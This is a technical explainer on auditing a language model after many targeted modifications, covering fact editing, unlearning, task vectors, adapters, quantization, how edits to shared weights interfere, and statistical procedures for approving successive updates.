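# Auditing a model that has received many targeted modifications

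## How a model comes to carry many modifications, and what an audit must establish

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. In each layer, the program multiplies a numerical representation of the text by some of these matrices. Training sets the weights by starting with random values and adjusting them slightly, many times, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Developers don't choose which weights store a given fact, such as the name of a head of state, and training produces no index of where it is stored.

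New reasons to change a model keep coming up after training ends. Facts go out of date, an author objects to the use of a book, a person demands the deletion of personal data, or the operator wants to run the model on cheaper hardware. Retraining from scratch on corrected data would resolve most of these cases cleanly, but it is expensive. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) cites this cost as the reason for writing facts directly into the weights, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) still calls retraining prohibitively expensive.

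Developers patch trained models with targeted modifications, each meant to alter one property and leave the rest alone. A single patch is fairly easy to reason about because the developer can compare the model before and after it. This becomes harder when the same weights receive many patches, each tested, if at all, only when it was added. An audit of such a model must establish the combined effect of all the patches.

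### The kinds of modification

A knowledge edit changes the model's answer about one chosen fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a standard point of comparison for editing methods, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). To develop ROME, they searched for where the model retrieves the object. They ran the same prompt three times: once normally, once with random noise over the subject's name, which usually destroys the answer, and once with the noise but with a single internal state restored to its clean value. If "Seattle" returns in the third run, that state matters. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, they found a cluster of decisive states in the middle layers, at the last token of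 the subject's name. Most of the effect there ran through the layers' feed-forward blocks, and little through attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another.

ROME then treats one matrix *W* in such a block as a store of key-value pairs. A vector *k*, the key, stands for the subject, and the product *Wk*, the value, carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method computes the key, searches for a value *v* that makes the model output "Paris", and replaces *W* with

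W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Because uᵀk equals 1, the new matrix returns exactly *v* for the key *k*, and the choice of *u* disturbs the rest of the store as little as this kind of update allows. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts in one calculation.

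Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, from a model. Part of the demand for it is legal, because Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the goal as a model whose outputs come as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the data. The oldest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable instead of more probable. Used alone, this tends to wreck the model, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on a second set of texts that the model should keep.

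Another approach changes the model's internal representations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sought to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons before a provider serves a model. Their method, now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the internal state that hazardous text produces towards a random direction and keeps the state that harmless text produces near its original value. Ren and colleagues class this as suppression rather than removal, because the knowledge may still be in the weights even if it doesn't appear in the outputs. They also review considerable evidence that gradient ascent, though intended to remove knowledge, mostly suppresses it too.

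Task vectors let a developer modify a model by doing arithmetic on all its weights. The developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small, specialised dataset) and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the task vector τ. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) add such vectors to a model to give it skills and subtract them to remove behaviour. The formula is θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ is the model's weights and λ sets the strength (negative for subtraction). In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier flagged as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on the same problem cut toxic output to zero but raised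 perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains for one purpose while the original weights stay frozen. The common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a large frozen matrix W₀. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a full checkpoint took 350 gigabytes and an adapter 35 megabytes. The operator can keep the adapter separate and swap it in when needed, or merge it by storing W₀ + BA as the new matrix. Subtracting BA later removes the adapter, if someone kept the adapter file and the weights have not been rounded in the meantime.

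Developers can put several adapters into the same matrix in this way, and they also merge whole fine-tuned models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) identifies a shared starting checkpoint as the most important condition for a successful merge. Networks trained from different starting points may hold the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated features.

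Compression fits the definition of a targeted modification a little awkwardly, because it targets size or speed and may alter nearly every weight. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights take one-eighth the memory of 32-bit weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the procedure loses precision by rounding each weight to one of them. Pruning deletes the parts of the model that contribute least to the output, either by zeroing individual weights, say two in every four, or by dropping entire layers. A developer who compresses a model wants its answers to stay exactly the same, but Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) show in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* that average scores can hide changes. In their tests, a stable overall bias score sometimes concealed opposite shifts for different demographic groups.

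### One model, 216 modifications

Suppose a company builds its assistant on an open model with eight billion weights. Over two years, its engineers make 200 fact edits, about two a week, as executives change jobs and products change names. They remove learned material 12 times, mostly because authors object to the use of their books, and once to remove knowledge of hazardous chemistry. They merge three adapters into the model, for legal drafting, German and the company's own programming tools. Finally, they quantize the weights from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the file from about 16 gigabytes to about 4.

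Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, supply a notation for this. They write *f* for the model and φ for a modification (their word is "intervention"), so φ₁(f) is the model after the first change and φ₂∘φ₁(f) the model after the first and then the second. One reads it from right to left. With f₀ for the model as the company found it, the assistant after two years is

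f₂₁₆ = φ₂₁₆ ∘ φ₂₁₅ ∘ … ∘ φ₁(f₀).

Each modification φᵢ also has a test of its own, κᵢ, which gives a score between 0 and 1. For a fact edit, κᵢ might be the share of questions about that fact that now get the new answer. The engineers can compute κᵢ(φᵢ(f)) straight after the change and κᵢ(φⱼ∘φᵢ(f)) after some later change φⱼ. The difference is what the later change did to the earlier one. Swapping the two gives a measure of order sensitivity,

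|κᵢ(φⱼ∘φᵢ(f)) − κᵢ(φᵢ∘φⱼ(f))|,

which is zero when the order makes no difference to that test. Kolbeinsson and colleagues' own example is a user who repairs a fact and later quantizes the model for a phone: the repair should survive the quantization. The reverse order is messier than the formula suggests. Most compressed formats do not accept edits directly, so in their experiments the researchers decompressed the model, edited it and compressed it again. An edit to a quantized model can therefore bring a second rounding with it.

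### Success, generalization and locality

The tests come mostly from research on knowledge editing, which has three standard measures whose names vary. Meng and colleagues explain them with an edit that makes the basketball player Michael Jordan a baseball player. Success (also "efficacy" or "reliability") means that the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Generalization means that it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, for example as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Locality (also "specificity") means that the model still says Kobe Bryant plays basketball. Jung and colleagues define the measures formally. Let f be the model before the edit, f* the model after it and o* the new answer. The model scores 1 on a question q about the edited fact, in the original wording or a paraphrase, if f*(q) = o*, and on any other question if f*(q) = f(q).

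A high score on one measure is weak evidence of a high score on the others. In the ROME experiments, plain fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a new fact succeeded 100% of the time, but the share of questions about neighbouring subjects that the model answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. The same gap can appear after a longer series of edits. *KLOD* (2026), which presents an editor built to protect locality, reports scores of 99.70 out of 100 for success and 44.75 for locality after 3,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. That locality score was the highest of all the editors compared.

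Locality is also the measure that depends most on which questions the tester chooses. In the ROME experiments, questions about random unrelated facts revealed little damage, because the damage falls on close neighbours. When two rival editing methods changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in the model, they also moved Robert Millikan, another physicist, into medicine. A question about the capital of Peru would not have revealed that error. To check for wider damage, researchers usually add a test of general ability such as MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

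The three measures apply less neatly to the other kinds of modification. For the removal of hazardous knowledge, success usually means a score near 25% on a four-choice test, the same as guessing. For an adapter, it means performance on its intended task. Quantization adds no new answer to check, so success means a smaller file, and everything else is a question of locality.

### Four questions for a joint audit

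An audit of the company's assistant has to answer four questions:

1. Did each change take?
2. Does it still hold after the later ones?
3. Did anything else change?
4. Can an outsider check this?

The question developers can best answer is whether a change took effect, at least for changes to facts. They ask the model about the fact in several wordings and count how often it gives the new answer. Removals are harder to verify because success is defined by comparison with a model retrained without the data, and developers don't have that model, since the purpose of removal was to avoid retraining. Instead, they check that the model fails to produce the material when asked, but this could also happen if the material were suppressed rather than removed.

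To check that modifications persist, the audit must repeat the same tests later. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), ROME's success rate on one group of facts dropped from 0.83 with a single edit to 0.06 with fifty, while a newer editor, AlphaEdit, stayed at about 0.84 even with a hundred. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already tracked how edits that once worked disappear as new ones are made. If the company's engineers reran every earlier test after every modification, they would run 23,436 tests over the two years, which a script could do easily. Knowing which tests should still pass is harder. Meng and colleagues rule out contradictory requests within a batch, so that Jordan cannot play both baseball and soccer, but over two years contradictions can arise legitimately. If a company changes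 its chief executive twice, it makes two edits, and the test for the first should now fail. Likewise, a fact edited in March may concern a book that the engineers removed in October. The audit therefore needs a list of the requests still in force, which may have rather fewer than 200 entries after 200 edits.

The search for other changes has no natural end, because it covers every prompt that nobody targeted. It also needs a baseline, which depends on whether the audit covers one modification or the accumulated model. An audit of one modification compares neighbouring versions, such as f₁₄₉ and f₁₅₀, on the test for change 150 and a sample of unrelated questions. An audit of the accumulated model compares f₂₁₆ with f₀ and applies every test still in force. A model can pass every audit of the first kind and still fail the second. Suppose each of the 216 modifications independently alters the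 answers to one unrelated question in a thousand. Each single-modification audit would show 99.9% locality, yet by the end about 19% of unrelated answers would have changed at least once. Some editing research does use the original model as a fixed baseline. *ALOE* (2026), for instance, measures locality by how far outputs on unrelated prompts match those of the unedited model. To make this comparison, the company needs to keep f₀, or at least its answers to a large and varied set of questions, and set aside the requested changes.

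How much an outsider can check depends on what they are given. A customer who can only send prompts, but has a list of the edits, can confirm that the model gives the new chief executive's name. They cannot tell whether its answers on Roman law have drifted since the company adopted it, because that requires the old model or a record of its answers. An inspector who has the final weights but no earlier checkpoint has much the same problem. An author who wants proof that their book has been removed may be asking for something nobody can yet provide, because Ren and colleagues conclude that no theory guarantees true removal from a large language model and no conclusive empirical method verifies it.

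## Why changes to shared weights disturb one another: the theory

Editing one fact changes a matrix that the model also uses to recall many other facts. One can work out algebraically how far each of them shifts. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for a long series of edits, starting from the ROME formula, in which a subject's key *k* retrieves the value *Wk*.

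### From one edit to many

Let W₀ be the matrix before any edits, and let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and the new value for edit i. With these indices, ROME's update is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + δᵢuᵢᵀ, where δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ and uᵢ = C⁻¹kᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

The vector δᵢ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix returned just before the edit, so its length measures how big the edit is. Each edit only adds a term, so after n edits the matrix is

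Wₙ = W₀ + δ₁u₁ᵀ + δ₂u₂ᵀ + … + δₙuₙᵀ.

Now take a fact j that nobody edited. Its value used to be W₀kⱼ and is now Wₙkⱼ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

disturbance to fact j = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = uᵢᵀkⱼ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ).

Every edit therefore moves fact j by a fraction p of the distance it moves the fact the developer meant to change. Fact j stays where it was if p is 0 and moves equally far if p is 1.

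The fraction p is easier to picture after whitening, a change of coordinates that multiplies each key by C^(−1/2) to even out the keys' spread in all directions. It is then the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of the edited key, so it is zero when the keys are perpendicular. Because only the edited key's length is in the divisor, p can differ depending on which of the two keys is edited. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an edit to the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would pass on 0.98 of its size to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, while an edit to Bukovsky would pass on 0.87 to Mayakovsky.

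For a fact that a developer edited at step j, the sum starts at j + 1, because edit j reset the value and erased the effects of earlier edits on it. In a series of 200 edits, the first is exposed to 199 later disturbances, the hundredth to 100 and the last to none. The oldest edits are therefore the most at risk if the edits are otherwise alike, although a single late edit to a closely related fact can do more damage than a hundred edits to unrelated ones.

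The same reasoning covers other changes to the matrix. If a developer adds any matrix *D* to *W*, the value of fact j moves by Dkⱼ, whether *D* is a merged adapter or the rounding error from quantization. Fact edits differ in that *D* has a simple form that one can write down from the list of edits.

### How much the keys overlap

An edit would not disturb other stored facts if all keys were perpendicular after whitening. But keys with d numbers can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that stores more than d facts must let some keys overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

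Hu and colleagues took 128 facts that all their models completed correctly and computed p for every pair at each layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Every layer of every model showed some overlap. The values peaked sharply at their mean of zero but had heavy tails, so most pairs hardly affect each other and a few affect each other strongly. Within a family, larger models had sharper peaks. Later layers showed more overlap than early ones, and the Llama-2 models showed more than smaller GPT-2 or Pythia models.

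Hu and colleagues interpret the sharper peak as weaker superposition in larger models. That is right for a typical pair, but a few pairs in a large model can still overlap almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the twenty largest overlaps decline gradually from 1.00 to 0.61. In the much larger GPT-J, the top fourteen are all 1.00 and the next is 0.13. The fourteen are seven pairs counted in both directions, including Mayakovsky with Bukovsky and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. If a developer edited Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer, Bukovsky's would become French too.

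Such pairs may overlap simply because the subjects' names end alike, though Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to a close relation between the facts. They took each key at the last token of the subject's name, and the two names in each of the seven pairs end in the same letters or digits, such as "-ovsky", "-aud" or ".1". Weaker pairs further down the list, such as Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, follow the same pattern. The model has combined little context by the first layer, so a key there may mostly encode the end of the name. ROME writes to a middle layer, where these pairs may not overlap and others may. An auditor who wants to know which facts an edit endangers should therefore compute the overlaps at the layer that the edit changed, rather than rely on a list of related topics.

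Hu and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates linearly and without limit, but their finding that the overlaps have a mean of zero complicates this. If positive and negative overlaps arrive at random, they partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 200 edits would do about 14 times the typical damage of one. Linear growth requires disturbances that keep pushing in the same direction, as a long run of edits on one subject might. In their test, repeated ROME edits to GPT-J lowered its confidence in correct answers to unrelated questions until it no longer gave those answers. This fits the formula, but a sharper test would be whether the facts with the largest computed overlap are lost first.

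### Two edits by hand

A small example shows why order matters. Let *C* be the identity matrix, so that whitening changes nothing, and let *W* be a single row that starts at (0, 0), so that each value is one number. The keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The developer wants the store to return 1 for k₁ and 0 for k₂.

Suppose the developer edits k₁ first. *W* becomes (1, 0), which returns 1 for k₁ as intended but 0.6 for k₂. The second edit has to remove that 0.6, so δ₂ = −0.6 and *W* becomes (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). *W* now returns 0 for k₂, but its output for k₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The formula gives the same change, 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36.

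In the opposite order, the edit to k₂ changes nothing, because the store already returns 0 for k₂. A test at that point would pass. The edit to k₁ then changes *W* to (1, 0), which raises the output for k₂ to 0.6.

Solving both requirements at once avoids the problem. The first number in *W* must be 1, and the second, b, must satisfy 0.6 + 0.8b = 0, so b = −0.75.

| Procedure | Final W | Result for k₁ (target 1) | Result for k₂ (target 0) |
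|---|---|---|---|
| k₁, then k₂ | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| k₂, then k₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both together | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The joint solution changes the value of an unedited third fact with the key (0, 1) by −0.75, more than either sequence does. This change grows as the keys of the two edited facts get closer. For k₂ = (0.96, 0.28), the second number in *W* would have to be about −3.4. With identical keys, no matrix meets both requirements. Batching therefore keeps the edits from disturbing each other, but it may change the rest of the model more.

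Repeating the edits also works here, but slowly. A second pass in the original order brings k₁ from 0.64 to 0.87, and each further pass removes 64% of the remaining error. A developer who finds a broken edit and reapplies it will disturb the other edit again, but by less than before.

### Batching when the edits arrive one at a time

A company that makes two edits a week can't solve them all together in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove that it doesn't have to. They start from the goal that MEMIT uses for a batch: come close to the new value for every edited key while changing the values of old keys as little as possible. They then derive an update that reaches the batch solution after every single edit. With some rearrangement it reads

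Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + λ(vⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼkⱼ₊₁)kⱼ₊₁ᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹, where Aⱼ₊₁ = Aⱼ + λkⱼ₊₁kⱼ₊₁ᵀ,

and λ sets how much weight the edits get. This looks much like ROME. The main difference is that the matrix *A*, which starts from the keys of the old knowledge alone, takes in the key of each new edit, whereas ROME's *C* stays fixed. The editor can thus take its own earlier work into account. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also accumulates all past edits in one such objective.

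In this setting, the order of the edits does not affect the result, so order sensitivity comes from the editor and is not an unavoidable property of the model. However, rounding errors can build up over many updates, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also takes the keys and values as given, so order could matter again if an editor searches for each new value in the already edited model.

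Contradictory requests, such as two successive changes of chief executive, also need care because both edits have the same key. Ordinary sequential editing handles them well because the last edit replaces the earlier one. A cumulative objective would target a value between those for the two names, such as 0.5 for equally weighted targets of 1 and 0. To avoid this, the developer has to remove the withdrawn request from the calculation, which is possible only if someone stored its key and value.

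The prediction of steadily growing damage also depends on the editor. Liu and colleagues derive upper limits on the size of the weights for three kinds of editor. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores past edits, as MEMIT does when applied repeatedly. It grows only logarithmically if the editor penalises disturbance to past keys, as AlphaEdit does, and it doesn't grow at all for the update that matches the batch solution. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes editors whose successive updates become nearly perpendicular, so that early edits help later ones.

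These limits describe the worst case and don't predict when a model will break. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, yet both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. If only the growth rate of the weights mattered, we would expect AlphaEdit to have lasted much longer.

The linear store is also only part of a model. Later layers process the value before the model picks the most probable token, so a shift from 1 to 0.64 may or may not change the answer. Damage can therefore build up for a long time while the model still passes every pass-or-fail test. Recording the model's confidence in each edited answer, as Hu and colleagues did for GPT-J, would reveal the decline earlier.

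The derivation also treats the keys as fixed. This is reasonable when all edits go into one layer, since that layer's keys depend only on what comes before it. But MEMIT edits several layers, so changing an earlier layer alters the keys in later ones. An adapter or quantization step that changes the early layers alters the keys for every edit at once.

### Why task vectors don't simply add up

A task vector changes weights in many layers at once, so a single key-value store no longer describes it. The usual approach is to expand the model's output around the base model. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x with weights θ. For a small change τ,

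f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ + ½τᵀH(x)τ.

Here J(x), the first derivative, measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. H(x), the second derivative, measures how the response to one weight changes when another weight changes.

Suppose a developer adds the vectors τ_A and τ_B. If their effects were additive, the result would be f(x; θ₀ + τ_A) + f(x; θ₀ + τ_B) − f(x; θ₀). Putting τ_A + τ_B into the expansion and subtracting this prediction cancels nearly everything, including the terms in which each vector interacts with itself. What remains, to leading order, is the cross term

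τ_Aᵀ H(x) τ_B.

This term can matter even when the two vectors change different weights. Consider a toy network with two layers of one weight each, whose output is w₁w₂x, with both weights starting at 1. One vector adds 0.5 to w₁ and the other adds 0.5 to w₂. Either alone raises the output from x to 1.5x, so if their effects simply added, applying both would give 2x. The actual output is 1.5 × 1.5x = 2.25x, and the extra 0.25x is the cross term. Real networks also multiply by each layer's weights in turn, with non-linear steps in between.

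Because H depends on x, the same pair of vectors may add up well on some inputs and badly on others. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) measures the gap in language models and finds this variation.

The cross term is close to zero if the model responds almost linearly to weight changes, because H is then small. It also vanishes if each vector affects only its own kind of input. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this second property weight disentanglement. In a disentangled model, the output on task A's inputs depends only on τ_A, the output on task B's inputs depends only on τ_B, and inputs that belong to neither get the base model's output. The model can still be highly non-linear within each of these three sets of inputs.

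Near-linear behaviour does not guarantee that edits won't interfere with one another. In a perfectly linear model the effects of two vectors always add, but one of those effects may be the damage that τ_B does to task A. In the example with two keys, the store was linear throughout, and the edits still spoiled each other. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the linear approximation, disentanglement requires J(x)τ_B = 0 for every input x of task A and J(x)τ_A = 0 for every input x of task B. For a single edited matrix, this is the condition p = 0.

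They prove that the condition holds if the two tasks rely on separate internal features, but note that real tasks often share features. As evidence of separation, they report that the columns of the weight matrices in a pre-trained image model are almost all perpendicular. This is weak evidence, since random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

### What tangent-space arithmetic adds

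Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether near-linear behaviour explains the success of task vectors. They used eight image-classification tasks and CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way and applied the resulting vectors to a linear approximation of each model. Accuracy on individual tasks fell considerably, so ordinary fine-tuning had used the models' non-linear behaviour.

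They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, which is what "tangent space" refers to. The smallest model's average accuracy with all eight vectors added was 76.5%, against 71.4% with ordinary vectors. Subtraction improved more, cutting accuracy on the task to be forgotten to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with about the same accuracy on a control task. By their measurements, linearized models are more disentangled, although linearity alone doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Disentanglement also seems to come from pre-training. When they started from random weights, single-task accuracy reached 48.5%, but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network.

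In later work, *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) target the remaining first-order damage directly by training each vector with a penalty on J(x)τ_B over the other task's inputs. Computing the penalty requires only a matrix that summarises J over those inputs, so the two teams need not share their data. The method only helps a developer who controls the training, not a company that downloads finished adapters.

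Linearization can also reduce accuracy on the individual tasks. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) report 87.5% accuracy for fully linearized models on six image tasks, compared with 93.8% for ordinary ones.

### How good is the expansion?

Hidekel and Raviv also pose the most serious challenge to the second-order account. They added a fifth of τ_B to a model already fine-tuned on task A and measured how well J(x)τ_B predicted the change in task A's outputs. The cosine between the predicted and actual changes (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one) was 0.95 with J taken at the fine-tuned model and 0.12 with J taken at the base model.

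To leading order, the two predictions differ by the cross term again, because moving the model by τ_A changes J by an amount that depends on H. During fine-tuning, the predicted response kept about the same length but turned until it was nearly perpendicular to the original, which requires a change about 1.3 times as long as the original response. So the cross term, together with any higher-order terms, is larger than the first-order term it corrects. An expansion around the base model can still explain where interference comes from, but in these image models it is a poor way to calculate how much there will be.

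In small trials with language models and LoRA adapters, predictions from the base model were better, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.68, but always worse than those from the fine-tuned model. For complete merges of the image models, a single prediction from the fine-tuned model had a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.79. A calculation from two points along the path to the merged model raised it to at least 0.96.

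The theory fits small steps better. *AdaRank* (2025) breaks task vectors into simple components and measures how adding them changes the loss (the error that training tries to reduce). The first-order term dominated the change, and the interaction between components from different tasks was secondary. A component is a shorter step than a whole task vector, which may partly explain why this result differs from Hidekel and Raviv's.

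The same expansion, applied to the loss, gives conditions under which a merge should be safe. In *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) show that if the vectors are small and the base model sits at a local minimum of the combined loss, an averaged model's loss is at most the average of the separate models' losses. Each separate model's loss is measured over all the tasks, including those it never trained on, so a legal-drafting adapter that drafts very well but ruins the model's German makes the guarantee useless.

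*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) drops the assumption about the base model and expands the loss around each fine-tuned model. The extra loss on task A is then at most a main term, ½dᵀH_A d, plus two terms that allow for imperfect training and large steps. Here d is the difference between the merged weights and the weights fine-tuned on A, and H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic and training has fully converged, the extra loss equals the main term.

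A developer could in principle use this to reject a bad merge before building it, but H_A is too large to compute for a real model, so a practical test must approximate it. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) compares the directions of two adapters' weights and finds them no more aligned than random directions. This low alignment limits the cross term only if the loss has the same curvature in every direction. In Moayedikia's own trial on a small transformer, an approximate version of the interference measure tracked the damage from merging, but no better than the plain distance between the weights did.

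## What can be proved about a model after many changes: the theory of verification

No formula yet predicts the damage from a set of modifications well enough to replace testing. To know whether modifications work together, a developer has to test them together, and the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of modifications.

### The arithmetic of joint checking

Twenty modifications form 190 pairs. Each modification can be present or absent, which gives 2²⁰ subsets, about a million. A developer can apply all twenty in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. At one test a minute, testing every pair would take a little over three hours, every subset about two years, and every order more than four trillion years.

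An audit of one deployed model needs far less, because that model contains one subset in one order. The company with 216 modifications can test f₂₁₆ directly. The large number of possible combinations matters more to a developer who ships every subset by letting customers switch adapters on and off. It also makes diagnosis harder. If f₂₁₆ fails a test, the cause may be any of the 216 modifications, or a combination that does harm only together, which could be any of 23,220 pairs or about 1.7 million triples.

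Errors in the tests add up as well. Suppose a developer makes twenty harmful changes, and each acceptance test passes a harmful change 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the tests catch all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one gets through with probability 64%. Reducing that to 5% would require each test to miss no more than about 0.26% of harmful changes.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Tests that share the same questions tend to miss things together, and if they always did, the 64% would fall to 5%. If no two misses coincided, it would rise to 100%. With two harmful changes instead of twenty, and independent misses, the probability is just under 10%.

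### Small losses that each pass

Acceptance tests usually allow a small loss, since scores vary a little anyway. These losses can add up over many changes, a problem already known in drug regulation. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the last one approved, a series of drugs can all pass even though each is slightly worse than the one before, which statisticians call bio-creep.

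*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. The paper scores the software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but any two consecutive updates together lowered both scores.

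Under a policy that compared each update with the last approved version, sensitivity ended at 71.5% and specificity at 71.9%, while the original version had about 79% on both. Comparing each update with the original instead kept both scores near 78%. But that second policy did worse in another simulation, in which the updates first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Any version that beat the original could pass, so the software lost much of its earlier improvement. Both scores ended at 74.9%, compared with 80.1% under the first policy.

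So neither f₀ nor the previous version is a sufficient baseline for the company's assistant. Feng and colleagues compare a candidate with every version approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. Because they stop there, they need no further correction for the number of comparisons per candidate. Across candidates, the error levels of the tests within a moving window of 15 time steps may add up to at most 0.2, which caps the expected number of bad approvals in the window at 0.2. In 50 runs of each simulation, the procedure made no bad approvals and ended at about 78% and 80%.

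This procedure slows improvement. When every proposed update was a real gain, specificity over the run averaged 75.3% under this procedure, 77.0% when updates were compared only with the last version, and 79.0% with no tests. A variant gives developers a larger error allowance after they prove an improvement. No version of the procedure can control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates, so the researchers suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

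The guarantee also requires fresh test data and a stable population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the relative performance of the versions change over time, their procedure ended with about 63% on both scores, although the first version would have scored 77%. People keep finding new uses for a language model, so its developer can't count on stable data. The developer would also have to choose a short list of scores beforehand, and an edit to one fact may damage another that no score covers.

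### Reusing the test questions

Good test questions are expensive, so most developers reuse them. Reuse weakens a test if the developer uses the results to guide changes to the model, because later versions may do better on those questions without being better in general.

The cost of avoiding this can be put in numbers. Suppose the company wants to know the accuracy of all 216 versions to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that good. If the engineers had settled on all the versions before seeing any results, a set of n questions would be enough, where

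n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

Here T is the number of versions, δ is the permitted chance of at least one error across all versions, and ε is the margin. The formula gives about 11,000 questions, fewer than MMLU contains. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives this formula and warns that it fails once test results influence the next version. Using a fresh test set for every version restores the guarantee but requires 216 times as many questions, about 2.4 million.

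Telling the developer less reduces the number of test questions needed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) reveal only whether a modification passed. The developer's possible choices then form a tree: one first version, two possible second versions (one after a pass, one after a failure), four third versions, and so on, up to 2ᵀ − 1 in total. A guarantee for the whole tree covers whatever path the developer takes. We therefore replace T in the formula by 2ᵀ − 1. Because only the logarithm of this number enters the formula, the company needs about 192,000 questions, which is 17 times as many as for versions settled in advance but a thirteenth of what fresh sets would require.

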